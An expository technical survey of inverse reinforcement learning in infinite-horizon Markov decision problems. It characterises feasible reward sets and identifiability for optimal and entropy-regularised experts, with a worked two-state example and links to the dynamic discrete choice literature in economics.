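# Recovering rewards from behaviour in infinite-horizon decision problems: feasible reward sets and identifiability

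## The problem: inferring a reward from behaviour that has no end date

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward an agent pursues from how it acts. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the reward. A designer assigns a number to each action in each situation, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. In the inverse problem, the observed agent is called the expert, though it may be a commuter or a firm with no special skill.

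Economists study the same inference under the name dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a case from each field. Engineers used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and recommendations based on the result improved global route quality by 16 to 24%. Economists estimated what Danish consumers want from cars while Denmark had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, then computed how the country would fare under lower rates. Copying past behaviour could not have predicted the effects of a lower tax, because the tax had hardly varied. People usually infer a reward, rather than just record habits, so that they can predict or produce behaviour in circumstances nobody has yet observed.

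Inferring a reward from behaviour is hard because many rewards explain the same behaviour. It is harder when the problem has no end date, because some of the clues that a deadline would provide are missing.

### States, actions and values

The usual setting is a Markov decision problem. At each step the agent is in one of finitely many states s and picks one of finitely many actions a. It receives a reward r(s, a) and moves to a next state s′. The transition law P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of each next state, which depends only on the current state and action. The steps continue forever. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of the same reward now. The transition law and the discount factor make up the environment.

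An example with two states, s0 and s1, is enough to show most of what goes wrong. The agent has two actions, "stay", which keeps it in its current state, and "move", which takes it to the other. The discount factor is 0.9. The true reward, which the observer does not know, is 0 in s0 and 1 in s1, regardless of the action.

A policy π is a rule that gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state. The value of a policy at a state is the discounted reward that an agent can expect from that state onward if it follows the policy. With S_t and A_t for the state and action at step t,

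V^π(s) = E_π[ Σ_t γ^t r(S_t, A_t) | S_0 = s ], with t running from 0 to infinity.

The sum stays finite because γ is below 1: a reward of 1 at every step for ever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 in the example. The Q-value is the expected discounted reward from taking one particular action now and following the policy afterwards:

Q^π(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V^π(s′).

The advantage compares that action with simply following the policy:

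Adv^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s).

A policy is optimal when no action in any state has a positive advantage. The values of an optimal policy satisfy the Bellman equation, by which the worth of a state is the best available sum of immediate reward and discounted worth of whatever comes next:

V⋆(s) = max_a [ r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V⋆(s′) ].

The equation has exactly one solution, even though V⋆ appears on both sides. If we put any two candidate value functions into the right-hand side, the results differ by at most γ times the original gap. Repeating the calculation therefore converges to V⋆ from any starting guess, though slowly when γ is close to 1.

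In the example, the optimal expert moves in s0 and stays in s1. Staying in s1 for ever is worth 10, so being in s0 is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. Staying in s0 for one step before moving is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, so "stay" has an advantage of 8.1 − 9 = −0.9 there. Moving in s1 is worth 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1, so "move" has an advantage of 9.1 − 10 = −0.9 there.

One more quantity is the occupancy measure, the discounted frequency with which a policy visits each state and action. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, scales it so that the frequencies add up to 1:

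d^π(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t Pr(S_t = s, A_t = a).

An expert who starts in s0 has occupancy 0.1 on moving in s0 and 0.9 on staying in s1. Weighting the rewards by these frequencies gives 0.9, and dividing by 1 − γ recovers the value, 9. The occupancy measure depends on the policy and the environment but not on the reward, so it is useful when the reward is unknown.

### The inverse problem and its many answers

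The inverse problem is to find r given the environment and the expert's policy π_E. In *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021) studied all the rewards compatible with the expert's behaviour. In the definition they use, a reward is feasible if π_E is optimal under it in the given environment, and the feasible reward set contains all such rewards. This set includes the true reward and many others.

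The simplest reward that fits any behaviour is a constant. If every action in every state gives a reward of 5, all policies are worth 50 in the example, so the expert's policy is optimal along with every other. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point to a less trivial reward, which is positive for the expert's own action in each state and zero for any other. If the positive reward is the same in every state, the expert's policy is always optimal, because it collects the largest possible reward at every step. If the rewards are unequal, the policy may not be optimal, because a large enough reward for moving in s0 would make it worthwhile to leave s1 and collect that reward again. Rewarding the expert's actions for their own sake explains the behaviour perfectly but is useless for predicting what the expert would do in another environment.

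The observer in these examples knows the policy and the environment completely, so none of this ambiguity comes from a shortage of data. More recordings would improve an estimate of π_E, but they would not shrink the set of rewards that fit π_E exactly.

### Where the question came from

Control engineers studied this problem first. Bellman and Kalaba (1963), in *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, started from an optimal policy and the constraints of a problem and worked back to the criteria that would lead to that policy, with solutions in some simple cases. Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, made the whole set of answers the object of study by posing the general problem of finding every performance index for which a given control law is optimal. He analysed it completely for linear systems with a single control variable and a quadratic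 loss.

Economists took up the problem in the 1970s because they wanted to infer utility functions from choices. Cao and colleagues trace part of their motive to Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that people's decision rules shift when policy shifts, so a model fitted to old decisions will give misleading forecasts of a new policy's effects. In 1987 John Rust extended the theory of one-off choices to choices over time, and in 1993 Hotz and Miller found a way to estimate such models from observed choice frequencies with less computation.

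In 1998, Stuart Russell raised the question in machine learning of how to infer a reward from behaviour, and observed that it has no unique answer. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterised the set of all rewards for which a given policy is optimal and offered three algorithms. Because the set was too large to be useful on its own, one algorithm used linear programming to pick the reward that best separates the expert's policy from other policies. Much of the work over the next two decades developed rules for choosing a reward from this set. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) credits Metelli and colleagues with turning attention back to the full set, which has since become the common framework for theoretical work.

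### Two models of the expert

To infer anything from behaviour, the observer has to assume something about how rewards lead to actions. Two assumptions dominate the theory.

The optimal expert maximises only expected discounted reward, so it typically takes a single action in each state. The observer learns that this action is at least as good as the alternatives, but not how much worse the alternatives are. In the example, an advantage of −0.9 for staying in s0 would produce the same behaviour as an advantage of −900.

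The entropy-regularised expert maximises reward plus λ times the entropy of its actions, where entropy measures how random a choice is and λ > 0. It plays every action with positive probability, in proportion to exp(Q/λ), where Q is the action's Q-value including the entropy bonus. With λ = 1, this expert moves in s0 and stays in s1 about 71% of the time each. At λ = 0.1 it behaves almost exactly like the optimal expert. When λ = 1, the natural logarithm of the ratio 71 to 29 is 0.9, which is how much higher the Q-value of moving is than that of staying in s0. An observer who knows λ can calculate the difference in Q-value between any two actions in the same state from their probabilities.

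Rawat and Rust doubt that people care about the randomness of their own choices, and economists explain that randomness differently. In Rust's model the agent always takes its best action, but the reward for each action includes a shock that only the agent can see, so its choices look random to an observer. Kang proves that the two models lead to the same policy if the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail) with mean zero and unit scale, and λ equals 1. No record of states and actions could then distinguish the models, so results about the entropy-regularised expert also apply to a large body of economics, even if people don't value entropy.

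### What changes when there is no last step

With an infinite horizon and a reward that does not depend on the date, an agent in state s faces the same problem at step 3 as at step 3,000, so its policy need not depend on the date either. This makes data easier to collect. Cao and colleagues point out that if every state can be reached from every other, an observer can learn both the policy and the transition law from a single long run of an entropy-regularised expert, by counting actions and transitions. With a finite horizon, the policy can differ at each date, so the observer needs many separate runs.

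In an infinite-horizon problem, the observer never sees a final decision, which would depend on immediate reward alone. Every Q-value is the sum of the immediate reward and the discounted value of the next state, and behaviour depends only on that sum. If an expert moves to s1, the observer may therefore be unable to tell whether the move itself is rewarding or being in s1 is.

Potential shaping makes this trade exact. Take any function φ that assigns a number to each state, and change the reward to

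r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + φ(s) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) φ(s′).

Along any path, the added terms cancel. The step from S_0 to S_1 contributes φ(S_0) − γφ(S_1), the next step contributes γφ(S_1) − γ²φ(S_2), and so on. After T steps only φ(S_0) − γ^T φ(S_T) is left, and the last term goes to zero as T grows. Every policy's value at S_0 therefore changes by φ(S_0), which leaves the ranking of policies and the advantages unchanged. Ng, Harada and Russell introduced this transformation in 1999 with the opposite sign, which makes no difference because φ is arbitrary. The formula averages over the next states of one particular environment, so the guarantee holds for that environment and, as Rawat and Rust stress, may fail under another transition law.

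Four rewards for the two-state example show how different the explanations can look. The optimal expert's policy is optimal under each of them.

| Reward | Stay in s0 | Move in s0 | Stay in s1 | Move in s1 | Values of s0 and s1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 9 and 10 |
| Payment for arriving | 0 | 9 | 0 | −9 | 9 and 0 |
| Fine for deviating | −0.9 | 0 | 0 | −0.9 | 0 and 0 |
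| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 and 10 |

Shaping the true reward with φ = 0 in s0 and −10 in s1 gives the payment for arriving. Staying in s1 then earns nothing, but the expert still goes there and stays. Setting φ to minus the true value of each state gives the fine for deviating, under which an agent that ignored the future would behave just like the expert. The constant reward is not a shaped version of the true one, because it makes every advantage zero. An entropy-regularised expert would choose at random under it, so an observer of that expert could rule out the constant reward but not the shaped ones.

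Now suppose the same problem stopped after a fixed number of steps with nothing to follow. At the last decision the future is worth zero and only immediate reward counts. Under the true reward, an agent in s0 gets 0 either way and has no reason to move. Under the payment for arriving, it moves to collect the 9. The two rewards lead to the same optimal actions at every earlier step and come apart at the final one. (An optimal agent with no reason either way might still move; an entropy-regularised one would toss a fair coin, and enough repetitions would expose the difference.)

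Cao and colleagues show that a finite horizon does not remove the ambiguity if the reward may change from one date to the next. The behaviour of an entropy-regularised expert can identify the reward up to a constant if the reward is the same at every date, the observer knows the terminal reward, every state is accessible, and the available actions lead to sufficiently varied patterns of visits. This theorem holds only for finite horizons because it relies on how the policy changes as the end date approaches, and with an infinite horizon there is no such change to observe.

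"Up to a constant" means that every reward that fits the data equals the true one plus some constant that is the same everywhere. Behaviour alone cannot identify the reward more precisely, because adding c to every reward raises every value by c/(1 − γ) and changes no choice under either model of the expert.

### The steps from behaviour to a usable reward

Anyone recovering a reward in such a problem must make a series of decisions, each of which depends on the ones before it.

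1. Model the expert. The choice is between an optimal expert, an entropy-regularised one, and some account of an expert who makes mistakes.
2. Compute the set of rewards that fit, as if the policy and the environment were fully known. A formula does this for each of the two main models. The choice here is what a reward may depend on: the state and the action, or the state alone.
3. Test whether the set comes down to one reward up to a constant. If it does not, the observer can look for further evidence, such as the same expert's behaviour under a second transition law or discount factor, or can add an assumption, such as a known reward for one action in each state.
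4. Estimate the set from samples. The cost depends on the kind of access: a generative model (a simulator that returns a sampled next state for any state and action the learner names), exploration step by step, or a fixed batch of recordings.
5. Choose one reward, if the purpose requires a single one. The rule for choosing may favour a wide margin over rival policies, say, or maximum entropy.
6. Reuse the reward in a target environment, which may differ from the source environment where the expert acted. Here the learner has to decide how much change the evidence can bear.
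7. Allow for constraints, if the expert had to keep some expected cost within a budget. The learner must then decide which parts of the behaviour to put down to the reward and which to the budget.

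## The rewards that make an optimal expert's policy optimal

Suppose the expert is optimal and the observer knows its policy and the environment exactly. Two results then describe every reward that makes the policy optimal. The first is a condition that the observer can check for any given reward, and the second is a formula that generates all the rewards that meet the condition.

### The condition on advantages

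Say that the expert "plays" an action in a state if its policy gives that action positive probability there. The condition comes from Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, and Metelli and colleagues put it in terms of advantages. A reward is feasible exactly when, under that reward,

- every action the expert plays has an advantage of zero, and
- every action the expert does not play has an advantage of zero or less.

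A feasible reward must meet the condition because if some action had a positive advantage, the expert could do better by taking it once and then returning to its usual policy, so that policy would not be optimal. The value of a state is the average Q-value of the actions the expert plays there, so the advantages of those actions average to zero. Since none of them is positive, they must all be exactly zero.

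The condition is also sufficient. If it holds, the value of each state under the expert's policy equals the highest Q-value in that state. The policy's value function therefore satisfies the Bellman optimality equation, whose only solution is V⋆, so the expert achieves the optimal value in every state.

In each state, advantages average to zero under the expert's policy, so if no action has a positive advantage, every action the expert plays has zero advantage. A single inequality is therefore enough, and *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (2024) defines the feasible set as the rewards under which no action has a positive advantage.

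The condition covers every state, including any that the expert never reaches. Suppose the expert in the two-state example starts in s1 and stays there for ever. A reward of 1 for staying and 0 for moving, in either state, is consistent with everything the observer sees, so the observer cannot rule it out. But it makes moving in s0 suboptimal, since staying there for ever is worth 10 and moving to s1 is worth 9. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) avoids this problem by stating the formula for an expert who visits every state.

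### When the reward depends only on the state

Ng and Russell began with rewards R(s) that depend on the state alone. The immediate reward is then the same for every action, so actions differ only in where they lead. We can relabel the actions so that the expert plays a1 in every state, and write P_a for the matrix whose row for state s lists the probabilities of each next state after action a. As a first step, Oh's lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* show that the policy is optimal exactly when P_a1 V ≥ P_a V in every row, for every other action a. This means that a1 must lead to next states worth at least as much on average as those reached by any other action.

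The values also depend on R. They satisfy V = R + γ P_a1 V, so V = (I − γ P_a1)⁻¹ R, where I is the identity matrix. The inverse exists because it is the sum of the matrices γ^t P_a1^t over all t, which converges when γ is below 1. Substituting for V gives Ng and Russell's matrix inequality:

(P_a1 − P_a)(I − γ P_a1)⁻¹ R ≥ 0 for every action a other than a1.

With n states and k actions, this amounts to n(k − 1) linear inequalities in n unknown rewards. In the example, the relabelled action a1 always leads to s1 and the other action always leads to s0, so both inequalities are equivalent to V(s1) ≥ V(s0). Since V(s1) = 10 R(s1) and V(s0) = R(s0) + 9 R(s1), a state-only reward fits the behaviour exactly when R(s1) ≥ R(s0).

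Sometimes no state-only reward can make the expert's policy strictly better than the alternatives. Suppose a state has three actions, one leading to state x, one to state y, and one to either with equal probability. If the expert chooses the third action, x and y must have the same value, because otherwise going straight to the better one would be a better choice. All three actions are then equally good under every state-only reward that makes the expert's policy optimal.

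*On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2019) gives a geometric test for such cases. The coefficients of each inequality form a point in n-dimensional space. Some reward makes the policy strictly optimal exactly when the origin lies outside the convex hull of these points, the smallest convex shape that contains them all. In the gamble, two of the points are negatives of each other, so the origin lies halfway between them and no reward makes the policy strictly optimal. The paper also lists a case in which only the zero reward fits, but this case cannot arise, because the coefficients of each inequality add up to zero and every constant reward therefore satisfies all of the inequalities.

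### A formula for every feasible reward

When the reward may depend on the action as well, Metelli and colleagues turn the condition on advantages into an explicit formula. A reward is feasible if and only if there are a number V(s) for each state and a number ζ(s, a) ≥ 0 for each action the expert does not play such that

r(s, a) = −ζ(s, a) + V(s) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

with ζ(s, a) set to zero for the actions the expert plays. There is no restriction on V.

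First take a feasible reward and let V be the value function of the expert's policy under it. Rearranging the definition of the Q-value gives r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′). Since Q(s, a) is V(s) plus the advantage, the reward equals the advantage plus V(s) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′). By the condition above, the advantage is zero for actions the expert takes and at most zero for the rest. Writing the advantage as −ζ(s, a) gives the formula.

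For the other direction, choose any V and any ζ ≥ 0, and build a reward from the formula. For an action the expert plays, ζ is zero, so r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) = V(s). Averaging over the expert's actions gives

V(s) = Σ_a π_E(a | s) [ r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ].

The expert's value function under the new reward satisfies this equation, which has only one solution, for the same reason that the Bellman equation does. The V chosen at the start is therefore that value function. Subtracting V(s) from the Q-value leaves −ζ(s, a), which is never positive, so the reward is feasible.

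The proof also shows that each feasible reward comes from exactly one V and one set of ζs. V(s) is the expert's expected return from state s, and ζ(s, a) is how much of that return it would lose by taking action a once and then resuming its policy. Metelli and colleagues point out that the expert's policy affects only the ζ term and the environment affects only the V term. The V term is potential shaping with φ = V.

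Adding up the rewards along a path makes the division plainer. The shaping terms cancel as before and leave V(s), so the value of any policy π under the reward is

V^π(s) = V(s) − E_π[ Σ_t γ^t ζ(S_t, A_t) | S_0 = s ].

An agent starting in s thus receives V(s) whatever it does, minus a penalty of ζ each time it takes an action the expert would not take. Under the true reward in the example, an agent that stays in s0 for ever incurs a penalty of 0.9 at every step. The discounted penalties add up to 9, which cancels the expert's value of 9 at s0.

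*Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022) proves versions of the condition and the formula for finite horizons without discounting. In this setting, each time step has its own V and ζ, and the reward may change from step to step. The paper's formula has a plus sign before the next-state term where there should be a minus.

### The formula in the two-state example

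The expert moves in s0 and stays in s1, so the two unplayed actions are staying in s0 and moving in s1. Four numbers generate every feasible reward: V(s0), V(s1), ζ(s0, stay) and ζ(s1, move). With γ = 0.9 the formula gives

r(s0, stay) = 0.1 V(s0) − ζ(s0, stay)

r(s0, move) = V(s0) − 0.9 V(s1)

r(s1, stay) = 0.1 V(s1)

r(s1, move) = V(s1) − 0.9 V(s0) − ζ(s1, move).

The true reward has V = (9, 10) and ζ = (0.9, 0.9). The reward for arriving and the penalty for deviating have the same ζ, but V = (9, 0) and V = (0, 0) respectively. The constant reward of 1 has V = (10, 10) and ζ = (0, 0).

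Eliminating V and requiring both ζs to be at least zero leaves two inequalities:

r(s0, stay) ≤ 0.1 r(s0, move) + 0.9 r(s1, stay)

r(s1, move) ≤ 1.9 r(s1, stay) − 0.9 r(s0, move).

An observer can pick any rewards for the two actions the expert plays, and the behaviour only sets upper bounds on the rewards for the other two. If the reward depends on the state alone, both inequalities become r(s0) ≤ r(s1), which agrees with the matrix inequality. Both ζs then equal 0.9 times the difference between the two rewards.

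### The shape of the set

The feasible set is a convex cone, meaning that the sum of two feasible rewards is feasible, and so is any non-negative multiple of a feasible reward. This follows from the formula, because the Vs and ζs add and scale along with the rewards and the ζs stay non-negative. *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces* (2024) proves that the set is also a closed convex cone when states and actions are continuous. The proof uses costs instead of rewards and considers only Lipschitz functions, whose steepness is bounded.

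With S states and A actions, a reward is a list of SA numbers. A deterministic expert plays one action in each state, which leaves S(A − 1) unplayed actions, each with its own ζ. These ζs and the S values in V give SA free numbers, so the cone has the same dimension as the space of rewards. If every ζ is positive, any small enough change to the reward gives another feasible reward.

Every reward has at least one deterministic optimal policy, so the cones of all A^S deterministic policies together cover the reward space. They overlap only at rewards under which some actions tie. The example has four cones, and the observer learns from the expert's policy which one contains the true reward.

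An optimal expert who mixes actions reveals more, because it must be indifferent between all the actions it plays. Each extra played action removes one ζ and one dimension. If an optimal expert plays every action in every state, only V is left, and the feasible rewards are those under which all actions are equally good. (This does not apply to an entropy-regularised expert, who plays inferior actions too.)

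We can also describe the cone using occupancy measures, because weighting the rewards by a policy's occupancy measure gives the policy's value up to the factor 1 − γ. For a given starting distribution, the occupancy measures of all policies form a polytope, and *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that it is the convex hull of the occupancy measures of deterministic policies. We can think of a reward as a direction in this space, and the optimal policies are those whose occupancy measures lie farthest in that direction. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) describes the feasible set as the normal cone at the expert's occupancy measure, which is the set of directions in which no other point of the polytope lies farther out. This agrees with the formula if the expert visits every state.

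The polytope has S(A − 1) dimensions and lies in a space of SA dimensions. The remaining S directions are those of potential shaping. In the example, if the agent may start in either state, the polytope is a quadrilateral with one corner for each of the four deterministic policies.

### Constants, bounds and strict gaps

The formula also yields the constant rewards, which fit any behaviour. Setting V(s) = c/(1 − γ) in every state and every ζ to zero gives every action a reward of c, so a constant reward is a shaped version of the zero reward.

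Theorists often assume that no reward exceeds some R_max in absolute value. This cuts the cone down to a bounded polytope, which still contains infinitely many rewards, including the zero reward and small constant rewards. The bound also limits both terms of the formula, V and ζ. V cannot exceed R_max/(1 − γ) in absolute value, which is the value of receiving R_max at every step. Metelli and colleagues give the same limit for ζ, which is correct if rewards are never negative. If they can be negative, ζ can be twice as large. This happens when the expert stays in a state and receives R_max at every step, while the action it doesn't play there has reward −R_max and leads to another state where the reward is −R_max at every step.

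*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* fixes the scale differently, by requiring rewards to be non-negative and add up to 1. This does not rule out any preference over policies, because adding a constant to a reward and dividing by a positive number leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. The true reward in the example becomes 0.5 for each action in s1 and 0 for each action in s0. The reward that penalizes deviating from the expert becomes 0.5 for each of the expert's actions and 0 for the others.

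If every ζ is strictly positive and the expert is deterministic, the expert's policy is the only optimal one. Any other policy takes an action the expert doesn't play in some state, so its value from that state is lower than the expert's. Metelli and colleagues state the result for all experts, but it fails for stochastic ones. An expert who mixes two equally good actions could drop either one and still be optimal, however large ζ is for the remaining actions. Strictly positive ζ also rules out constant rewards whenever there is a choice of actions.

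The freedom to choose ζ goes beyond potential shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that shaping is the only addition to a reward that preserves the optimal policies under every transition law. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that this remains true even if the optimal policies must be preserved only under a much smaller set of transition laws. In a single environment, the observer can also raise or lower any positive ζ without changing the optimal policy.

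### Testing a candidate reward

An observer may already have a reward in mind and want to know whether it explains the behaviour. The condition on advantages gives a direct test:

1. Solve V(s) = Σ_a π_E(a | s) [ r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ] for V. There is one linear equation for each state.
2. Compute the advantage r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) − V(s) of every action in every state.
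3. Accept the reward if no advantage is positive.

The observer can test a candidate reward by evaluating the expert's policy under it and checking whether any deviation would do better, without having to find an optimal policy for that reward. Because the conditions are linear in the reward, a linear programme can also search the whole set of feasible rewards, which is how Ng and Russell select a single reward from it.

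One candidate reward matches the true reward in the example except that it gives 0.5 instead of 0 for staying in s0. The expert never stays in s0, so the values are still 9 and 10. Staying in s0 has an advantage of 0.5 + 8.1 − 9 = −0.4, and moving in s1 still has an advantage of −0.9. Both advantages are negative, so the expert's policy is optimal under this candidate, even though the candidate rewards something the expert never does.

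A reward of 1 for staying and 0 for moving again gives values of 9 and 10 under the expert's policy, but staying in s0 has an advantage of 1 + 8.1 − 9 = 0.1. This candidate therefore fails, since an optimal expert with this reward would have stayed in s0.

The result of the test can depend on the discount factor. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extends the feasible set to pairs of a reward and a discount factor, for observers who do not know how heavily the expert discounts the future. For the candidate that assigns 0.5 to staying in s0, the advantage of staying there is 0.5 − γ and the advantage of moving in s1 is −γ. The candidate therefore explains the expert's behaviour if γ is at least 0.5. With a smaller γ, the expert would do better to stay in s0 and collect 0.5 at every step than to forgo 0.5 once to reach s1.

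## The rewards behind an entropy-regularised policy

An optimal expert's behaviour sets only upper limits on the rewards for actions the expert doesn't play. An entropy-regularised expert plays every action, and how often it plays each one shows how much better or worse that action is than the others. The rewards that fit this expert's policy differ only by potential shaping.

### The objective and the softmax policy

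The entropy of a policy in state s is −Σ_a π(a | s) log π(a | s), using natural logarithms. It is zero if the expert always takes the same action, and reaches its maximum, log k, if the expert picks among k actions with equal probability. The entropy-regularised expert maximises

V^π(s) = E_π[ Σ_t γ^t ( r(S_t, A_t) − λ log π(A_t | S_t) ) | S_0 = s ].

The second term averages to λ times the entropy at each step.

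Write V(s) for the highest value the expert can achieve from s, and Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′). In state s the expert has to choose action probabilities m(a) that maximise Σ_a m(a) [ Q(s, a) − λ log m(a) ]. To solve this, define

L(s) = λ log Σ_a exp(Q(s, a)/λ) and π(a | s) = exp( (Q(s, a) − L(s))/λ ).

The definition of L makes these probabilities add up to 1. Since Q(s, a) = L(s) + λ log π(a | s), the quantity to maximise equals

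L(s) − λ Σ_a m(a) log( m(a)/π(a | s) ).

The sum is the relative entropy between m and π, which is never negative and is zero only when m = π. The expert therefore plays π, which is known as the softmax policy, and the value of the state is L(s). This gives a new Bellman equation:

V(s) = λ log Σ_a exp( [ r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]/λ ).

A "log-sum-exp" replaces the maximum in the ordinary equation and exceeds it by at most λ log k. Kang proves that a log-sum-exp never changes by more than the largest change in its inputs. Applying the right-hand side of the equation to two candidate value functions therefore multiplies the largest difference between them by at most γ, as before, so the equation has exactly one solution.

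In the two-state example with λ = 1, both states offer the same two destinations and the reward doesn't depend on the action, so the value of s1 is 1 higher than that of s0. Going to s1 therefore has a Q-value 0.9 higher than going to s0, and the expert moves in s0 and stays in s1 with probability e^0.9/(1 + e^0.9) = 0.711. The values of s0 and s1 are 12.41 and 13.41, which are higher than the optimal expert's 9 and 10 because they include the entropy bonus. Rewards contribute 6.40 of the 12.41, and entropy contributes 6.01.

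### One reward for every value function

The definition of the softmax policy rearranges to λ log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). The left side is known to an observer who knows the policy and λ. The right side is an advantage that includes the entropy bonus. Theorem 1 of Cao and colleagues turns this into a description of every reward that fits. Fix the environment, λ and a policy π that plays every action with positive probability. For any function v of the state, there is exactly one reward under which π is the expert's best policy and v is its value function:

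r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′).

At most one reward makes π the optimal policy with value function v. Any such reward satisfies λ log π(a | s) = r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) − v(s), so r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) + v(s).

It remains to check that this reward works. By construction, r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s). Putting v into the right side of the log-sum-exp equation gives

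λ log Σ_a exp( log π(a | s) + v(s)/λ ) = v(s) + λ log Σ_a π(a | s) = v(s),

because the probabilities add up to 1. So v solves the equation, and since the equation has only one solution, v is the value function. The softmax policy is then exp( (Q(s, a) − v(s))/λ ) = π(a | s), as required. Cao and colleagues prove the middle step differently, using Jensen's inequality to show that the gap between the value function and v can be neither positive nor negative in any state.

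Every reward has a value function, so the formula generates all the rewards that fit the policy. If we subtract one of these rewards from another, the log π terms cancel and leave potential shaping, with φ equal to the difference between the two value functions.

Counting unknowns gives the same answer. A reward consists of SA numbers, but the policy has only S(A − 1) independent ones, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. This leaves S numbers free, one value for each state.

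### What the action probabilities add

The term λ log π(a | s) replaces the penalty −ζ(s, a) in the formula for an optimal expert, and the data determine this term exactly. In the example, the feasible set shrinks from a four-dimensional cone to a two-dimensional plane.

Rewards in the plane can't be rescaled freely, as those in the cone can. Doubling the true reward in the example would raise the probability of heading for s1 from 71% to 86%, so an observer could tell the two rewards apart, but only if they knew λ. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2025), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, note that behaviour cannot separate λ from the scale of the reward, since doubling both leaves the policy unchanged. They set λ to 1 and measure rewards in the resulting units.

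The extra information is hard to collect when λ is small. At λ = 0.1, the expert in the example stays in s0 only once in about 8,100 visits. Multiplying the logarithm of that probability by 0.1 gives −0.9, the same advantage that staying has for the optimal expert. An observer who knew the policy exactly could calculate this advantage, but one with a few hundred recordings would probably never see the action, so estimating log-probabilities is a separate problem.

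Setting v to zero everywhere gives the simplest reward that fits, r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s). In the example, this is −0.341 for each action that leads to s1 and −1.241 for each action that leads to s0. These rewards produce the same 71% as the true reward. They equal the earlier "fine for deviating" of 0.9 with 0.341 subtracted from every reward.

The reward λ log π contains neither γ nor P, so an expert with this reward would choose each action with the same probabilities in every environment. It therefore doesn't help predict how behaviour would change in a new environment, but it can be used to compare policies in the original one. Van der Laan and colleagues show that the difference in expected reward between two policies is the same under λ log π as under the true reward, because shaping changes the value of every policy by the same amount. For example, starting in s0, always heading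 for s1 earns 9 under the true reward, and always heading for s0 earns 0. Under log π, the two policies earn −3.41 and −12.41, also a difference of 9.

### The same result in economics

Economists reached this result earlier, when Rust showed in 1994 that choices alone do not determine the payoffs in a dynamic discrete choice model. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, worked out which further assumptions would determine them. Like Rust's, their model includes private payoff shocks, which may follow any known distribution (Gumbel shocks give the softmax policy). Once the researcher fixes the distribution of the shocks, the discount factor, and the current and future payoffs of one reference action, exactly one set of payoffs for the other actions fits the choices. A different assumption about the reference action gives different payoffs that fit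 equally well.

Magnac and Thesmar prove this for two periods and state that it extends to any finite number. Later papers often cite the result for infinite horizons, but it covers only finite ones. They also explain that in a one-off choice, the data identify the difference in payoff between any two actions, whereas in their two-period model, the data identify only the difference in payoff between taking action i followed by the reference action and taking the reference action twice.

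Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, give the infinite-horizon version. For the softmax case, it follows from Theorem 1. Write r_a, log π_a and v as lists with one entry for each state, and P_a for the transition matrix of action a. The theorem then reads r_a = λ log π_a + (I − γP_a) v. Solving this for v with the reference action J and substituting the result gives

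r_a = λ log π_a + (I − γP_a)(I − γP_J)⁻¹ (r_J − λ log π_J).

The data give everything on the right-hand side except r_J, the rewards of the reference action. Since r_J has one entry per state, it has as many unknowns as v.

### Fixing the values with an anchor action

Economists usually choose v by declaring the reward of one action known in every state, most often zero. This action, which may differ from state to state, is called the anchor action. The observer can then recover the full reward in two steps:

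1. Solve v(s) = r(s, a_s) − λ log π(a_s | s) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a_s) v(s′), where a_s is the anchor action in state s. There is one linear equation for each state, and only one solution.
2. Put v into the formula of Theorem 1 to get the rewards of all the other actions.

Some decision problems have a natural anchor, an action whose payoff is known. Rawat and Rust describe a study of serialised fiction in which readers can always quit and receive a payoff of zero from then on. Many problems have no such action. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) explains that researchers commonly set one action's payoff to zero because they rarely have data on its payoff or on the values of states.

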